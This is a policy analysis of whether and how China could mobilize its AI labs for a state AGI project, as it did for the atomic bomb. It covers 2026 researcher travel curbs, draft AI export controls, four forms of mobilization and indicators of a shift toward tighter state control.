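When China built the bomb, the state was the only customer, the scientists had few other employers, and top leaders protected the project for years. To mobilize AI in the same way, Beijing would have to recreate these conditions even though AI companies sell to the public and their researchers can change jobs.

### Customers other than the state

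Mao's government had no competing suppliers for the atomic bomb, whereas a ministry buying an AI model in 2026 can choose among at least eight Chinese developers, compare their scores on public tests and wait for the next price cut. The developers also don't need the ministry's business, because they have other customers in China and abroad.

Officials have more influence over the demand for chips. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance steer state-linked cloud companies and data centers away from Nvidia, guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a minimum of orders. This arrangement is closer to the bomb program, although private AI companies still compare Chinese chips with foreign ones whenever they can get both.

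The state could run an AGI project without being the only customer, because research needs funding more than it needs buyers. DeepSeek became famous on its founder's hedge fund money. The state could pay far more, since the computing plan that officials were drafting in June 2026 comes to about 400 billion yuan a year, roughly three times what Alibaba has promised to spend. But a lab that worked only for the state would learn less from its users. Unlike the bomb's designers, AI developers benefit from the complaints and habits of people who rely on their product for work and soon discover where it fails.

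Cybersecurity may be an exception. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Chinese authorities are deeply worried that Mythos, a model Anthropic offers to cybersecurity professionals, might exploit flaws in Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has said China needs its own Mythos. State agencies would be the main customers for such a model and would care little about the price. They could test it by checking whether it found real flaws. If Beijing ever makes building a frontier model a national task, a cybersecurity model seems a more likely first choice than AGI.

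### Researchers with other employers

During the Two Bombs, One Satellite program, the Party could order physicists to move to the nuclear ministry, whereas AI researchers today can negotiate their pay. The news site Semafor reports that ByteDance is offering its AI team special stock options to prevent defections, and that a Chinese robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist. Researchers who hold options in a start-up have a reason to stay and to oppose any reorganization that would make those options worthless.

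Some of the offers come from abroad. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that Meta named 11 researchers when it announced its superintelligence lab in June 2025, and that seven of them were born in China. People who have settled in the United States tend to stay. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, finds that China now draws more of its researchers home because they can work on frontier models there, which was rarely possible five or ten years ago.

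Beijing has responded by making it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. In March 2025, officials were only advising leading researchers to avoid certain trips (Park 2026, *China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself*). By May 2026, government agencies required some people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which first reported the requirement, relied on unnamed sources. Academics, public employees and executives of state firms had faced such limits for years, but applying them to employees of private companies was new (Fortune 2026).

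In September the limits spread to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chips, who now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). This is not a general ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family. Officials plan to add people to the restricted list over time, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), which summarized the same report.

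Separate exit rules, in force since 15 September, let the government stop any citizen who has violated rules on technology exports from leaving the country. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story, quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, who warned that officials can define the offenses vaguely and adjust them easily. An engineer who is unsure what counts as a violation may decide not to take a foreign job or even attend a foreign conference.

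The limits are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, so the published claims are forecasts. Bloomberg's reporters expect that people with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. If so, the policy would keep established researchers in China but lose some of their successors. It could also discourage people from returning. Tencent and ByteDance have hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google, and anyone considering such a job must now take into account that the move may be hard to reverse.

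*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), by an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, forecasts instead that elite researchers will keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less, and that the main loss will be the tacit knowledge that travels with people. The forecast about elite researchers already looks doubtful for China, where the approvals apply mainly to them. The forecast about tacit knowledge seems right, and the loss affects China more than the United States as long as American labs are ahead and have more of that knowledge.

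The travel limits restore only part of the control the bomb program had over its scientists. They keep researchers from leaving for foreign employers, but a researcher can still resign from DeepSeek and join ByteDance. To prevent that, officials would have to restrict hiring inside China, and there is one report of an attempt. Noqta, a technology site that relays other outlets' stories, says authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company. That would protect one local firm from its competitors, but it falls far short of assigning researchers to a national project.

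Even a complete ban on changing jobs might not produce good research. A manager can check whether a factory has delivered a valve, but often can't tell whether a researcher has shared their best idea. In the bomb program, patriotism and fear of war supplied much of the motivation that orders could not. Competition with the United States may motivate some AI researchers in the same way. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that Western countries' institutions are strong partly because researchers are free to leave for better posts. The same freedom within China's AI industry probably helps good methods spread quickly between Chinese labs.

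### Protection from the top

The third condition looks easier to meet. AI has been a declared national priority since 2017, almost as long as the nine years between China's decision to build an atomic bomb and its first test. No faction in the leadership is known to oppose making AI a priority.

The leadership has protected AI as a field but not the companies that build it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, the finance company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Ma almost disappeared from public life. In February 2025 Xi invited him to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Founders who remember those years know that official favor can end within weeks and return when the economy needs it.

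Favored companies still face several regulators with differing aims. In September 2026, InternetUA relayed a report that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's best labs, on suspicion of passing users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Zhou Enlai settled such conflicts for the nuclear ministry. A private lab has no one to do this unless the leadership makes it part of a national project, which is one reason a founder might welcome closer ties to the state.

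Protection also depends on who is in power, as Deng's cuts to strategic technology programs showed. Xi is 73, and the next Party congress is due in 2027, though he could stay in power for many more years. Private ownership makes a lab somewhat less exposed to a change of leader. Liang's control of DeepSeek would let him keep working toward AGI if a later leadership lost interest, as long as he still had money and chips.

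### The July 2026 talks and what followed

In the summer of 2026, officials discussed tighter control over the labs. The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry held meetings over about a month with leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). Officials from the planning agency also attended. According to people familiar with the talks, participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials talked about making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law, and raised the possibility of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

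In April the planning agency had already ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had violated export control law, so moving a company's headquarters abroad no longer puts its founders beyond Beijing's reach.

The clearest result of the talks came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) sets out the official case that China now exports technology as well as importing it and must prevent the loss of core technologies. The draft has several levels:

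- *Banned.* Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or of agents for defense and critical infrastructure.
- *Restricted.* Exporters would need permission for models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above that size.
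- *Easier licensing.* Open-source exports, and Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad, would get a simpler procedure.
- *Exempt.* Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would also be outside the controls.

This is milder than what officials had discussed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, notes that the exemption for online access could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. Companies earn most directly from foreign users through online access, whereas anyone can run a downloaded model without paying its developer. The draft therefore leaves the companies' foreign income intact while giving the government a say over transfers of the technology itself.

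The 2-trillion-parameter threshold is crude because a smaller model with better training can outperform a bigger one. A company could deliberately stay below the threshold, although the separate clause on world-leading capabilities might still apply to it.

The draft's first effect on the leading labs was paperwork, because exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day it came out, before the public comment period ended on 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 became available for download that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

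Less came of the other two proposals. The September exit rules punish people who break export rules but do not create the national security offense that officials had discussed. The October draft does not cover funding. InternetUA reports that since the Manus sale, Beijing has taken steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, and Noqta reports that Zhejiang officials screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders. Such screening can keep a foreign investor out, but it does not give officials control over DeepSeek's research.

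The same is true of nearly everything Beijing did to the labs in 2026. Officials tightened their control over which people, companies and model weights may leave the country, but left the labs to decide what to train. Washington did something similar in June, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its most advanced models and the company had to disable them for everyone. That order did not amount to nationalizing Anthropic. Export limits are as useful to a government that only wants to keep an advantage as to one preparing a national project.

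### Four forms of mobilization

"Mobilizing the AI industry" could mean anything from subsidized electricity to a secret laboratory. The table lists four forms that cover most of this range, from loosest to tightest.

| Form | Who decides what to train | Who owns the results | What it would gain | What it would break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided competition | Each company | Each company | Many approaches, and income from customers | Very little, though companies duplicate work |
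| Consortium led by one firm | The leading firm, within a task the state sets | The members, by agreement | Chips, software and models designed to fit together | Trust, if the members are rivals |
| Shared national compute | Each lab, once a state body has given it chips | Each lab, perhaps with rights for the state | Larger training runs by several teams | Companies' control over chips they paid for |
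| Single merged project | A director whom the Party appoints | The state | The largest possible run, at sites that are easier to guard | Competition, the value of shares and most outside income |

Yu calls **guided competition** "managed pluralism", an idea she takes from the official slogan "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The government provides energy, computing centers, domestic chips and trained people. For example, planners place data centers near new wind and solar bases in the northwest, so that electricity is available when the centers open. Companies compete using these resources, and provinces and cities compete to attract the companies. The pluralism is real because the state doesn't choose the winning model in advance, but officials manage it through what they supply and what they forbid.

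Lin sees much less management, and describes China's AI industry as a "knife fight" that Beijing struggles to control. In his account, there are some 5,100 companies, and more than thirty provincial governments support their own favorites. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments, rather than national security or Beijing's strategy. Chinese commentators call the result involution (内卷), competition so intense that people work harder without earning more.

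Yu and Lin disagree less about the facts than about whether Beijing intends them. Yu sees rivalry between provinces as part of Beijing's design, while Lin sees it as a sign of disorder. The price wars support Lin, since no planner would choose to deprive the country's best labs of the income they need for chips. But Lin also accepts that Beijing has the legal power to compel companies. Beijing has mostly not used that power to decide what they build. Their fierce competition has produced models a few months behind the American ones, so officials have little reason to stop it.

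**A consortium led by one firm** already exists for lithography, with Huawei as coordinator. This arrangement works best when the members make different things. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, and a consortium that put both companies' engineers in one building might fix the problem faster than either could alone. Two language-model labs would gain much less from working together and would risk more. In a consortium with Alibaba, for example, Moonshot would have to show its training methods to a company that competes for the same customers.

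Ownership of intellectual property would be a further obstacle. Johnson writes that under a 2025 government plan, firms in major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools and accept centralized arbitration of disputes. A maker of machine parts might accept this in return for guaranteed orders, but an AI start-up has few assets apart from its methods and staff. If Johnson's reading is right, the start-up's founder would have good reason to keep its best team off such projects.

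**Shared national compute** would leave the labs separate but have them train on the same machines. The government could begin with the state telecom companies' data centers and lend them, at no cost, to the labs with the best proposals. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own much of the best computing power, and a national cluster without it would be far smaller. If the state took over their chips, or gave them to competitors, the companies would buy fewer next time or put more of them abroad. Paying a market price would avoid this, but letting the companies keep using the chips would be cheaper.

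**A single merged project** would most closely resemble the bomb program. Liang would have to give up control of DeepSeek or run the project as an official. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, and Alibaba is listed in both Hong Kong and New York. If the state moved a listed company's researchers to a government laboratory, investors would wonder which company was next. City governments would also lose the local champions they had paid for, and Lin's account suggests that they would resist. The Central Science and Technology Commission outranks them, so it could probably force a merger through. Getting the same work out of people who had lost their shares and independence would be harder.

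### Where current policy falls

China's policy toward the AI labs in late 2026 is still guided competition. The labs decide which models to build, own them and compete on price. Some elements of tighter mobilization exist around the labs. There is a consortium for chipmaking equipment, and officials are linking state computing centers into a network, though mainly to sell spare capacity. Nothing on the public record resembles a merger of the labs into one project.

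Johnson would place the system further along. He predicted in June 2025 that private AI firms would increasingly have quasi-public obligations, such as sharing data and coordinating their research plans with state priorities, in exchange for capital, contracts and state data. The 2026 controls on travel and exports fit his prediction that firms would owe the state more, but the labs accepted them without getting a national project's resources in return. The labs have also continued to set their own research plans so far.

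### Arguments for tighter control

The best reason for China to combine its developers' computing power is that chips are scarce. The United States may have ten times as much computing power as China, and eight or more Chinese developers share China's supply. Pooling five equal clusters would allow the largest training run to happen about a year sooner. Separate labs can make up some of that difference with more efficient methods, but an American lab can adopt the same methods and still have more chips.

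A state project might end up with fewer chips than its member firms had before joining. Alibaba and ByteDance can train models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia because they are ordinary commercial customers there. The US government could much more easily cut off an openly declared Chinese AGI project, and foreign data center operators would have good reason to turn it away.

Supporters of mobilization can also point to duplicated work. Several labs prepare similar data, fix similar software faults on Huawei chips and train similar models. Chinese labs already avoid some of this duplication by releasing weights and describing their methods, which rivals copy for free. But in May 2026 Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system that would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use, according to an official court journal cited by the Straits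 Times. If officials stop labs from publishing their best work, the labs will learn less from each other, and the case for merging them will grow stronger.

A government that believed AGI was near would not want the model weights on the servers of a company whose staff change jobs every year. One guarded site is easier to protect than eight offices, but a thief who got in would find everything. If secrecy kept AI researchers isolated from each other, as the Shenzhen lithography teams are, they would repeat each other's failed experiments, which is the waste that the merger was supposed to end.

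### Arguments against it

The main argument against a merger is that it would end the competition that produced China's best models. In the autumn of 2026 Moonshot passed labs that had ranked above it in June, so a committee choosing one lab in June would probably not have chosen Moonshot. Competing teams inside one project could keep some of this rivalry, as "horse racing" does in other fields, but a losing team could ask its patrons for another chance instead of running out of money as a losing company does.

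A simple calculation shows how much the loss of competition matters. Suppose a merger brings a one-time gain of one year, and afterward the merged project progresses more slowly than the separate labs would have, by a fraction s. After t years it has lost st years of progress, so its advantage is

1 − st years,

which falls to zero when t = 1/s. If bureaucracy slows the work by 20 percent, the project is ahead for five years and behind after that. If it slows the work by half, the advantage lasts two years. The calculation is generous to the merger, because it counts a year's growth in compute as a full year of progress and ignores the months lost while people move and argue over who is in charge.

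A merger therefore makes more sense to a leadership that expects AGI soon. If AGI is two years away, even a badly run project might reach it first, but if it is ten years away, a merger that slowed the work by more than 10 percent would leave China worse off. The leadership's belief about timing may matter more than its view of central planning, and nothing in the 15th Five-Year Plan suggests that it expects AGI within two years.

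The effort also risks losing talent, which travel limits can only partly prevent. They can keep a senior researcher in the country, but not a student who isn't yet important enough to restrict. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, says the limits could undercut Chinese firms' own efforts to keep prized engineers. Officials may reply that the most valuable people are few, that most of them want to live in China anyway, and that they can be paid well. That is plausible for a project lasting a few years, but less so for one that needs new recruits for a decade.

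Private investment in AI would be much harder for the state to replace than the firms' revenue. Zhipu's sales of $105 million in 2025 would be a small item in the state budget. But Alibaba spends on AI because it expects to earn the money back from cloud customers, and investors put billions into DeepSeek because they hope its shares will rise. If the firms were merged into one project, the state would have to replace that spending every year, and the project would compete with pensions and the armed forces for funds. The state that funded the bomb program controlled almost the whole economy and could ignore what people wanted to buy.

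### Signs of a move to a tighter form

Beijing would be unlikely to announce a secret AGI project, but each change of form would leave traces in places that outsiders can watch.

- *From guided competition to a consortium.* A ministry would name a lead company and give it a task with a deadline. Rival labs would publish joint papers or release a joint model, and their engineers would appear together on patents. A rule requiring labs to share training methods or data would be stronger evidence than a ceremony at which they signed a cooperation agreement.
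- *From a consortium to shared national compute.* A state body would gain the power to allocate chips that private companies own, or to approve large training runs. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would report lower spending on their own data centers, or large payments from the state for using them. Several labs would describe training on the same cluster.
- *From shared compute to a merged project.* Senior researchers from competing labs would stop publishing and stop changing jobs at about the same time. Founders would leave their posts or sell their shares to state bodies. The labs would keep their consumer apps running but bring out no new frontier models, and Huawei's best chips would become hard to buy.

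If the government mobilized private firms, it could keep the lead company's name secret, as it tried to do with the lithography project. It would have more trouble hiding the mobilization if labs that had been releasing a new model every few months stopped, or if control of a company listed in Hong Kong changed, because the company would have to disclose the change.

Other events would be much weaker evidence of mobilization. State funds may buy more small stakes in the labs because they expect a profit. Officials who fear leaks may require more researchers to get permission to travel. Speeches may mention AGI more often because companies do. A rule that stopped researchers from moving between Chinese labs would be stronger evidence than any of these, since the state's only reason to give up a free labor market inside China would be to decide who works where.
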